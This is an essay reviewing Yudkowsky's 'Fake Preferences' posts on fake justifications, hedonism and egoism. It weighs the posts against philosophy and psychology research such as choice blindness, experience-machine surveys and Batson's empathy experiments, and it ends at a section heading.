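# Yudkowsky's "Fake Preferences" posts on happiness, selfishness, religious morality and simple goals

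## The posts and the mistake they describe

"Fake Preferences" is a group of short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, about the reasons people give for what they value. Yudkowsky argues that people often explain all their choices by one simple motive, such as pleasure, self-interest or fear of God, when their choices show that they care about many things. The four essays that make this case first appeared in late 2007 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had already tried to describe what goal a very powerful AI ought to have in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

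That job explains why a run of essays about everyday excuses ends by discussing machines. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, a half-comic progress report from early December 2007, Yudkowsky complained of constantly meeting people who claimed to have found the one simple goal that would make everything turn out fine if programmed into an artificial superintelligence. He meant to answer them in *Fake Utility Functions*, which he had planned for 1 November, straight after *Fake Justification* went up that day. It appeared on 6 December, some thirty posts later, because each time he tried to write it he found something else that readers would need first.

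Yudkowsky wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and chose group selectionism, the old idea in biology that evolution makes animals restrain themselves for the good of the group. He had to introduce evolution first, and the introduction grew into several posts. He then published "Fake Selfishness" and "Fake Morality" on 8 November and a post on means and ends on 15 November. Later that month he wrote "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" because happiness was one of the simple goals he heard proposed most often.

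The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* rearranges the posts. Its fifth volume, whose contents Bensinger lists in *Mere Goodness*, opens with a part called "Fake Preferences", which begins with the essays on happiness, selfishness, morality and utility functions, in that order. The part's other three essays, "Detached Lever Fallacy", "Dreams of AI Design" and "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", date from the summer of 2008 and discuss mistakes people make when imagining artificial minds. "Fake Justification" appears much earlier in the book, as the tenth essay of *Against Rationalization*. This separation is a little unfortunate, since the first four essays in "Fake Preferences" rely on its argument.

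### Ends, means and scores

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because it leads to something else they value. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper wants the car keys to open the car, the car to reach the supermarket, and the supermarket for its chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to take the keys. An instrumental value, unlike a terminal one, disappears when it no longer leads to something else the person values.

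A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much an agent wants it. It can have as many terms as needed. Suppose someone choosing how to spend an evening scores each option as

2 × (own pleasure) + 3 × (a friend's welfare) + 1 × (learning something true).

A night of television that rates 5 for pleasure and 0 for everything else scores 10. A night helping the friend that rates 2 for pleasure, 3 for welfare and 1 for learning scores 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so the person chooses to help. A person whose function contained only the pleasure term would watch television instead.

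Both people end up with a single number for each option, which often causes confusion because that number can combine several values. Value monism is the view that only one thing is valuable for its own sake, and value pluralism is the view that several things are. A monist's utility function has one term, and a pluralist's has several. Some pluralists would reject even a weighted sum of those terms, because they think there is no rate at which friendship can be traded for truth. Eckersley raises a related worry, about objectives that cannot be reduced to one another, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The vocabulary is also an idealisation. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek caution in the wiki entry *Terminal Value* that nobody knows how well, if at all, the idea of a terminal value fits living things.

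### The neutral search

A justification is fake when the reason someone gives for a choice played no part in making it. Yudkowsky starts with Christians who have stopped believing but still insist on revering the Bible, now as a source of ethical advice or as great literature. If literary merit were the reason, they should revere the best-written book instead. Yudkowsky thinks *The Lord of the Rings* is far better written than the Bible, but nobody shows reverence for it by wearing a small ring around the neck in place of a cross.

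The second case is a friend who buys a gem-studded laptop for $1 million while many people have no laptop at all. When challenged, the friend says that the purchase creates work for the laptop maker and its advertising agency, whose staff then buy meals and haircuts, and that this stimulates the economy until everyone has a laptop. But $1 million would also buy 5,000 of the $200 laptops that the One Laptop Per Child charity designed for children in poor countries. That would create work too, and the laptops would go directly to people who lack them. Anyone who set out to spend $1 million on getting laptops to the poor would have found this option quickly. The friend never had that goal and bought the laptop on the thought "Ooh, shiny".

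In both cases, the test is whether someone with no stake in the answer, searching through the options by the stated criterion alone, would have ended at the same choice. For the Bible, that means reading candidate books impartially to find the best-written one. Yudkowsky allows that fame is a fair way to draw up the shortlist, so the Bible could be on it alongside Shakespeare. But a Christian would find it hard to read the candidates impartially.

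The test assumes that a reason has to single out one option, which makes it stricter than it looks. That assumption fits buying a laptop, since the money can be spent only once. It fits literary praise less well, because a reader can admire the Bible's prose without thinking it the best in the world, and doesn't need to search through a million books to do so. The test does challenge the narrower claim that literary quality explains why this book, and no other, gets a special kind of reverence.

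Yudkowsky then imagines a cannier friend, who admits to having bought the jewelled laptop because it was shiny. This friend has since resolved to spend money only on getting laptops to people without them, and claims to have looked into it and found that the jewelled laptop is the most efficient way to do so. Yudkowsky replies that this would be an amazing coincidence. If there are 100 ways to spend the money and one is best for people without laptops, a process unrelated to their needs, such as attraction to gems, will pick that one about once in 100 tries. Before hearing further evidence, one should therefore think it 99% likely that the friend is wrong.

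The friend's later investigation is further evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the friend would have been to approve the laptop if it were *not* the best option. If the friend would have approved it regardless, the approval adds no information and the chance that the laptop is the best option stays at 1 in 100. If the friend would have approved a bad purchase half the time, the chance rises only to about 1 in 50. If the friend would have approved a bad purchase just once in 100 times, and would never have rejected a good one, the chance rises to about 1 in 2.

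This arithmetic also deals with the objection that a reason found afterwards can still be a good one. Mathematicians guess a theorem first and prove it later, and nobody thinks less of the proof. Yudkowsky accepts a new search if it really could overturn the conclusion, because the conclusion then depends on the search as well as on the original impulse. A proof meets that condition because, barring error, a false theorem can't be proved. Yudkowsky thinks most self-criticism doesn't meet it, because people inspect their own conclusions out of duty and greatly overestimate how likely they are to change their minds. The philosophical paper *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* also finds the problem in the later search, where whatever drew the person to the conclusion biases both the hunt for justifications and the weighing of them. The paper suggests this is probably pervasive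 among professional philosophers too.

The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the charge of fakery less important than it first appears. Showing that a reason is fake shows something about the person's history, but not that the choice was bad. The 5,000 cheap laptops refute the friend, and would do so even if the friend were perfectly sincere. The coincidence argument also depends on how unrelated the two things are. Attraction to gems has nothing to do with poverty relief, but a love of the Bible may well have something to do with how parts of it are written, and the closer that connection, the smaller the coincidence.

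### Do people misstate their reasons?

Yudkowsky offers no experiments for the claim that people give reasons which did not move them, though psychologists had by then been running such experiments for thirty years. In the classic paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe what looked like a consumer survey in shops, where they asked passers-by to pick the best-quality garment from a row of four. In one version, 52 people were shown four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried look. People also favoured the right-hand end in a version with 378 people and four different nightgowns.

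Another of their studies comes closer to a fake justification, because people in it gave as a cause something that had no effect. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by consulting a common-sense theory of what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inward.

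Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, pointed out that position may not have been the real cause of shoppers' preferences in the stockings study. If shoppers examined the pairs one after another from left to right, the order of comparison could have produced the preference, and people who denied being swayed by position would not have been mistaken. I think this weakens the study but doesn't refute it, because the pairs were identical and any difference in quality a shopper cited wasn't there. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the case, objects that the skeptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process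 is a proper target of introspection. That may defend introspection, but it does little to help someone accused of a fake justification, which is a false claim about causes.

A group at Lund University in Sweden later found a way to detect when individual people gave false explanations of their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. The rest of the time, they mostly explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had,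 such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, and other experiments have since produced it with consumer products and moral decisions.

The participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 64 people each saw eight swaps and took a memory test at the end. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% afterwards. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they let pass. Some thought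 they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps for part of the experiment. The memory test is an indirect measure, and people may respond differently to a card trick done in person than to a picture on a screen. Still, the old detection figures can't be taken as the share of people who noticed. This is little evidence that people's stated reasons are honest, since eight of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected said they had given reasons for the swapped pictures anyway.

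The best evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Paid observers who saw all the same choices judged the weights less accurately, so participants were not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

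These findings are compatible. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report accurately when the real influence is prominent and sounds like a sensible reason, and the size of a home meets both conditions. Morris and colleagues had told participants to watch how they chose, and nobody in the study had a creed to defend. Someone who professes a grand principle is in a different position, though no experiment here tests such a person directly. So I would not presume that professed reasons are fake. They can be fake without the speaker knowing it, but whoever makes that accusation has to show it case by case.

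### When the excuse starts to steer

Yudkowsky writes as though a fake justification has no effect on what people do later. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) presents an economic model which suggests that it can. In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, but Bob goes anyway, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

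Say the game is worth 180 to Bob and the drive through the snow costs him 200, in units where a dollar counts as 1. Staying at home leaves him at −100, the price of the ticket. Going leaves him at 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, so he ought to stay. But Bob also wants his earlier purchase to look right in hindsight. In the model he picks both an action and a rationale, meaning a set of preferences he could plausibly claim as his own, so as to maximise

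(1 − γ) × (real utility) + γ × (utility under the rationale − the best he could have got under that rationale).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much Bob cares about being justified. If he stays at home, no rationale can justify buying the ticket. He would have been 100 better off without it, and his total is −100. If he goes, he can tell himself that he loves basketball enough for the game to be worth 300. By that standard, buying the ticket and driving through the snow were not mistakes, so the second part of the formula is zero and his total is −120 × (1 − γ). This is higher than −100 when γ is greater than one-sixth.

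The excuse has to be believable. Suppose Bob had instead paid $100 for a financial contract that loses him another $20 if he uses it in a snowstorm. He would let it lapse, because he couldn't persuade himself that he prefers less money. He also needs a past decision of his own to defend. If he had got the ticket free and lost $100 to a high utility bill, he would stay at home.

The theory has worked examples, but they don't rule out other explanations of why people throw good money after bad. If it is even roughly right, it makes real values harder to tell from professed ones. Bob's great love of basketball played no part in his buying the ticket, so it is a fake explanation of the purchase. But on the day of the storm it has a weight of γ in his decision and leads him to make the drive, and someone who saw only the drive would take him for a devoted fan.

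## The claim that people want only happiness

The futurist Greg Stock predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that doing science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, "so I'll make sure never to take them."

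Stock seemed surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky, who tells the story at the start of *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. In the post, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that every human desire comes down to wanting ourselves and others to be happy, which he had just read in Sam Harris's *The End of Faith*. He asks whether we should care about the things that make us happy, apart from the happiness they bring. He sets aside two related questions. One is whether every kind of happiness fits on a single scale. Someone could think that only happiness matters and still doubt that the pleasure of a good meal converts into the pleasure of a good marriage. The other is whether people can value anything outside their own minds. Someone who cares only about happiness can still care about other people's.

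Yudkowsky concedes that people tend to do what makes them happy. He also concedes that moralists have gone wrong by caring about other things, as legislators did when they outlawed oral sex. But he gives two arguments against treating happiness as the only reason for acting. The first is that it would then be hard to explain how we could care about anyone else's happiness, except as a way to get a warm glow ourselves. This argument applies only to people who say they are only ever after their own happiness, which is a narrower view than the one he set out to reject. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters, no matter whose it is, already treats other people's happiness as an end. Even the people the argument does apply to may simply accept that nobody cares about others for their own sake.

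The second argument is better. An action can have a consequence that isn't the main reason for it. If Yudkowsky gets a headache while writing a blog post, he may take an ibuprofen. He values being free of pain for its own sake, but he may take the tablet mostly to keep writing.

The claim therefore has to meet a standard that Yudkowsky remembers from a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. To reduce all value to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consequence of our decisions that matters. Showing that it follows from most of them, or even that it is the most important consequence of all of them, isn't enough. Suppose someone enjoyed the result of every choice they made for a year. They might have wanted only enjoyment, or they might equally have wanted to cure patients and beat their friends at chess, and enjoyed succeeding. To tell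 which, we need a case that offers the enjoyment without the success.

### Joy without the discovery

Stock's pill is such a case. Yudkowsky also considers the reverse, a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody sees them. He would not value it, and he can't think of any lifeless object he would value as an end. Everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere, so he doesn't think art or knowledge is good by itself. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it.

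A weighted sum, like the one for choosing how to spend an evening, can't express this, because it would give points to a discovery that nobody enjoyed. Let J be the amount of joy, and let D be 1 if the discovery is real and 0 if it isn't. Yudkowsky offers no formula, but one that fits is

J + 2 × J × D.

A pill that gives 10 units of joy scores 10. A real discovery that gives only 6 scores 6 + 12 = 18. A real discovery that gives nobody any joy scores 0, like the screensaver. Happiness appears in every term, yet this person prefers the 6-joy discovery to the pill, which gives more happiness. Anyone who checked only whether happiness was always present would mistake this person for a hedonist.

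A hedonist might answer that Yudkowsky would simply be unhappy knowing that the discovery was fake. Yudkowsky's next case is meant to block this reply. It involves a holodeck, a room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any surroundings and company. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with "mindless wallpaper" in a holodeck, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter one himself, even if a pill could make him forget it afterwards. He also imagines someone secretly steering people towards some outcome. He would value that future less than one where people reached the same outcome by their own efforts, because he values freedom.

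### From one refusal to many values

Yudkowsky concludes that he has "a lot of terminal values", including art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and that none of them strictly reduces to anything else. His examples don't establish this. Refusing the pill shows, at most, that he values one thing besides happiness. The holodeck and manipulator cases may not show any further values, because all three cases involve something fake or unearned, and someone who valued only happiness and a genuine connection to the world might refuse all of them. To show that friendship and science are separate terminal values, he would need to compare two equally happy and equally genuine lives, one with friendship and the other with science, and show that the difference still mattered to him.

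A single value may even be enough. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre points out that hedonists could change their view and value "pleasure in the real world" instead of pleasure. That theory would be monist, though not very simple, and it would give up the claim that only feelings matter.

What people want can also differ from what they ought to want. A man can want revenge for its own sake, although it would ruin his life and be wrong. Psychological hedonism is a claim about motives. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. People have long failed to separate these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes Jeremy Bentham, who began his best-known book by saying that pain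 and pleasure determine both what we shall do and what we ought to do.

Yudkowsky asks what we *should* care about, but his answer mostly describes what he does care about. A hedonist about well-being can accept that description and still say that Yudkowsky's life would go better with the pill. Hedonists since John Stuart Mill have expected people to pursue other things for their own sake, because those who chase happiness directly often miss it. Yudkowsky could reply with a standard view, described in Pallies's *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025), that some things are good for us because of our attitudes towards them. If that view is right, his attitude to the pill is relevant to what is good for him, but the post doesn't argue for that view.

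### Would people really refuse?

The refusal is also a self-report of the kind that "Fake Justification" teaches readers to distrust. Yudkowsky predicts what he would do in a situation he has never been in, and gives a flattering reason for it. His real reason might be discomfort with taking a strange drug, just as the shoppers who chose among identical stockings may have been swayed by something they never mentioned. One could test this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter if the stated reason is the real one, and seeing whether people's answers change.

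Researchers have done this with a thought experiment similar to Stock's pill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel, without their realising that none of it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. For decades, most philosophers thought this refuted hedonism about well-being. Lorenzo Buscicchi surveys the later work in *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug in, as did 71% in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version of the story.

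Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked philosophy students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine, and asked whether they would leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly all of them chose to stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality, apparently in this version. This result shows little, since someone can value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. In a more telling version, students were told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. They split evenly between leaving and staying, according to Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). The samples were small, but if a love of reality explained why people refuse to plug in, far more students should have chosen to leave for Monaco.

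Weijers attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss, so they may refuse the machine unless its pleasures seem worth about twice what they would give up. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted a free swap. Weijers's 2014 study tried to reduce this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. This time 55% chose pleasure over reality.

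This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the machine to show that reality makes our lives better, but it gives much less support to the claim that people want only happiness. Someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss because they prefer what they know is still turning down bliss. A psychological hedonist would have to add that people think the familiar life will be more pleasant, which contradicts the story, or that leaving it is too painful to contemplate. So the experiments cast doubt on Yudkowsky's explanation of the refusal without showing that people ultimately want only pleasure.

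Failures of imagination raise a similar issue. In Weijers's 2014 study, 34% of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% had added something to it, such as that the machine was scary. Out of 100 participants, 84 refused and 16 accepted. Excluding the 44% of refusals with either problem leaves about 47, which is still nearly three times the number who accepted.

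Some of these supposed failures support Yudkowsky. People told researchers that they had responsibilities to others, or that they couldn't ignore a husband and son. They weren't following Nozick's rules, since he had said that everyone else could plug in too. Their answers are also weak evidence about well-being, because a duty to your son may be bad for you. But concern for a son is relevant evidence of whether people want anything besides their own pleasure.

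Yudkowsky's own example fits least well with a result from Hindriks and Douven. When they replaced the experience machine with an "experience pill", the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Their pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, so Buscicchi treats the choice as one between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. The pill also differs from Stock's, which was supposed to replace scientific work. Someone on an experience pill could presumably keep their friends and continue their research, and enjoy both more. The result suggests that many people object less to artificial joy than Yudkowsky does, though it doesn't show that they care only about pleasure.

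### Newer versions of the machine

Later philosophers tried to avoid these biases by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. Rowland (2017) asked people which of two such lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% picked the real one. But the study didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. Choosing the real life gives up no pleasure, and if there is a probability *p* that reality has some value *v* of its own, that life is worth *p* × *v* more on average. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts should therefore choose it. Nozick's original question was better in this respect, since people had to give up pleasure to stay in the real world.

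Inglis (2021) asked about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants, at a Chinese university, said that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Buscicchi objects that some may have pictured boredom or found the idea disgusting, and that asking about everyone at once may bring in moral judgements. Moral judgements are a problem for a study of well-being, but less so for Yudkowsky, who was talking about where he wanted to steer the future, because people's moral views are part of what they want for the future. Of all these studies, this one is the closest to his question.

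### Can a hedonist explain the refusal?

Psychological hedonists can still say that people refuse the machine out of a desire for pleasure, whatever they believe about their motives. Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Buscicchi replies that this assumes psychological hedonism is true and relies on unconscious desires for which there is no proof. He accepts the weaker claim that pleasure partly explains the refusal. People put off going to the dentist because the thought of it is unpleasant, although they would be better off going. They may refuse the machine for the same reason, even though Nozick told them to disregard any distress about plugging in.

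That also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument about the forgetting pill. The pill removes any distress he might feel after entering the holodeck, but not the distress he feels when he decides, and a hedonist can say that this earlier distress is what moves him. But the obvious explanation for that distress is that he already cares about something the holodeck lacks. Silverstein's argument has a similar weakness, because how a desire began doesn't settle what the person wants now. A child may take up the piano because praise is pleasant and, years later, care about playing well when nobody is listening.

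A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck gets no happiness from it afterwards, so hedonists sometimes fall back on saying that she acted on the feeling of importance she attached to the choice. This changes the claim. Anyone who makes a choice must in some sense rank it above the alternatives, and if that ranking counts as "happiness", the theory is true of every possible choice, including refusing the pill, and we can no longer learn from it what people want.

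The dispute has continued on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a February 2025 post that readers scored at −1, links to *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*.

### Wanting and liking

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, first asks people whether they would let scientists hook them up to a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for a very long life, then launch them into deep space so that nobody could interfere. Most say no. People's reports of their own desires can be wrong, so he then turns to neuroscience, which treats wanting and liking as separate processes in the brain.

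Researchers can measure liking without asking anyone. Rats and human infants both lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. Very salty water normally makes rats gape too, but rats that are short of salt lick their lips instead. Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward. Wanting depends on the brain chemical dopamine, but liking doesn't seem to. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food, but show no more sign of liking it. Drugs that block dopamine make people want cocaine and amphetamine less, but don't reduce the pleasure they get from them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as ever.

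Another experiment counts against the possible hedonist reply that the mice work harder because they expect more pleasure, even if they don't get it. Researchers gave rats intense doses of salt when the animals were short of it for the first time, and recorded brain activity associated with wanting. These rats had never found such strong salt pleasant, so they couldn't have learned to want it from past enjoyment. Muehlhauser suggests that people confuse wanting with liking because some of the same neurons carry both signals.

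This is good evidence against the idea that only pleasure motivates us, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an imaginary machine. But as a commenter on the post objected, few hedonists argue that we should maximise pleasure because it is the only thing people desire. Hedonistic utilitarians say that pleasure is what is worth wanting, which a study of rats can't disprove.

The evidence also doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's list of terminal values. Another commenter suspected that people would give in to an experience machine if one were easy to get, and pointed to the hypnotic pull of the online game *World of Warcraft*. That may be true, but people can give in to a game and feel guilty about it. Dopamine can make someone crave a drug they no longer enjoy. That craving is a desire for something other than pleasure, but hardly anyone would count it as a terminal value alongside friendship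 and freedom.

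## The claims that people are purely selfish, or good only from fear of God

In *Fake Selfishness*, Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he was purely selfish and that Yudkowsky should be too. Yudkowsky replied that most religious people he met did what they wanted and then found a religious reason for it. If their religion told them to stone unbelievers but they preferred to be nice, they found a religious justification for being nice. People who believed in selfishness seemed to him to do the same, since they could find a selfish reason for any kindness they felt like doing.

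The man disagreed, so Yudkowsky asked why a selfish person would want others to be selfish, rather than preaching altruism and exploiting the converts. The man replied that a selfish Yudkowsky would see the benefit of playing a productive part in the economy, instead of passing laws that infringed on the man's private property. But Yudkowsky was already a libertarian and didn't support such laws. He also thought of himself as an altruist, and had therefore turned down better pay to do work that he expected to help many people, including the man. Converting him to selfishness might well have left the man worse off, and the man could surely have found more profitable uses of his time.

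Yudkowsky then asked whether the man had set out to be selfish and discovered that winning converts was the most selfish thing he could do, or had wanted converts and then looked for a way to describe this as good for himself. The man admitted that Yudkowsky might be right "about that last part". The question applies the idea of a neutral search from "Fake Justification", because someone looking only for personal gain would be unlikely to end up persuading others to be selfish without being paid for it.

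### Being selfish and recommending it

Psychological egoism is the claim that people ultimately pursue only their own interest, while ethical egoism is the claim that they morally ought to do whatever best serves it. The man described himself as selfish and also recommended selfishness. If he thought everyone was like him, the recommendation was odd, because people who are already purely selfish don't need to be told to be selfish, although they might need advice on doing it more competently.

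One inconsistent believer refutes neither claim. An ethical egoist who gives up his time to improve other people's philosophy may still have the right theory, like a doctor who smokes. Psychological egoism looks easier to refute, because it covers everybody. May (2011) points out in *Psychological Egoism* that a single ultimate desire for someone else's good would refute it. But the man's preaching doesn't show that he had such a desire. Although Yudkowsky got him to admit that he might have invented his selfish reason afterwards, he may still have had a less dignified one, such as enjoying argument or wanting to look clever.

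Egoists can usually find a selfish motive for a good deed. In a story that May retells, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them. Because an egoist can explain any good deed this way, the philosopher Joel Feinberg suspected that no conceivable behaviour would count against the theory. May replies that egoists have clearly said that an ultimate desire for something other than one's own benefit would refute them. Such a desire is hard to detect, but anyone who studies motives faces that problem.

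Stretching "self-interest" to mean whatever a person wants makes egoism empty, just as stretching "happiness" made hedonism empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want, so by this definition they are equally selfish. May blames an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens, even if the person feels no satisfaction or is dead. An egoist could say instead that the first soldier wanted to escape years of guilt. That is at least a real claim about his motives, but the guilt, like Yudkowsky's distress about the holodeck, suggests that he already cared about something else.

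The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a more modest theory, "predominant egoism", according to which people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. This is plausible, and the soldier's case doesn't refute it, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people are purely selfish.

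### Stubbed toes and stolen money

In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests some questions for people who call themselves selfish. Would they die immediately to save the Earth, or live in comfort for another year and then die along with it? Would they rather stub a toe, or have a stranger tortured for fifty years if they would never know about the torture? He asks selfish libertarians only whether they would steal $1,000 from Bill Gates if nobody could ever find out.

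The questions remove the usual selfish reasons for behaving well, such as avoiding punishment or later distress. But they are hypothetical, so a person can give a decent answer without giving anything up. A perfectly selfish person would say "I'd stub my toe", because the other answer would make them look like a monster.

The question about Gates could also reveal a motive that is neither selfish nor altruistic. Someone might refuse to steal out of respect for property, without caring about Gates. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls the desire to uphold a moral principle for its own sake "principlism". If anyone has such a desire, psychological egoism is false, even if nobody has ever wanted another person's good for its own sake.

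### Taking Elaine's place

Batson has spent decades testing whether empathy makes people want to help others for those others' own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the experiments in detail. Everyone agrees that people who feel empathy tend to help more. Egoists can easily explain this by saying that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and people help to make the feeling stop. If so, people who can make it stop by leaving should often leave.

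In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. It was really a recording of an actor. Elaine said a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each observer whether they would take her place. Some were free to go if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave the observers a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, showing values and interests either very like their own or very different. The table shows how many of the 11 students in each group agreed to take the shocks.

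| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

Students who felt little empathy mostly left if they could, while those who felt more mostly helped whether or not they could leave, as one would expect if they wanted to end Elaine's suffering and not just their own discomfort. But when the researchers described the shocks in a later experiment as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students with high empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with a real desire to help that a strong desire to avoid pain can outweigh, but it also fits Kavka's predominant egoism rather well.

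An egoist can answer that leaving the room doesn't end the distress. Most people who abandoned their mother in grave trouble would expect to keep thinking about her after they left, and students who felt for Elaine may have expected something similar. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily.

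A 1986 experiment by Fultz, Batson and others tested whether people help because others will think badly of them if they don't. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. The researchers told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would know if they refused. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time, whether or not their choice was secret.

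This result has not held up well. *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates and found that neither the instructions nor the secrecy significantly changed how much the students helped. Students who felt more empathy did help more, and the researchers call the replication partially successful. But some people may simply be both more sympathetic and more helpful than others, so this correlation doesn't show that empathy causes helping. An earlier online study of 680 people, by McAuliffe and colleagues, had strongly supported the link between empathy and helping.

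Experiments with real money have also given mixed results. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* found that a common exercise in taking the other person's perspective did not make people more generous. But in *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who saw that the recipient was suffering gave away more than 70% of their money after researchers induced empathy. Seeing someone in pain may increase generosity more than trying to imagine how they feel.

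The Stanford Encyclopedia's two articles differ over how much Batson has shown. *Egoism* calls his experiments very bad news for psychological egoism, while *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* says they are not conclusive. The second verdict seems safer after the failed manipulation in 2024. Still, the egoist explanations he tested have mostly predicted the results less well than altruism has, and egoists have to keep finding new ones.

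### Kindness disguised as a purchase

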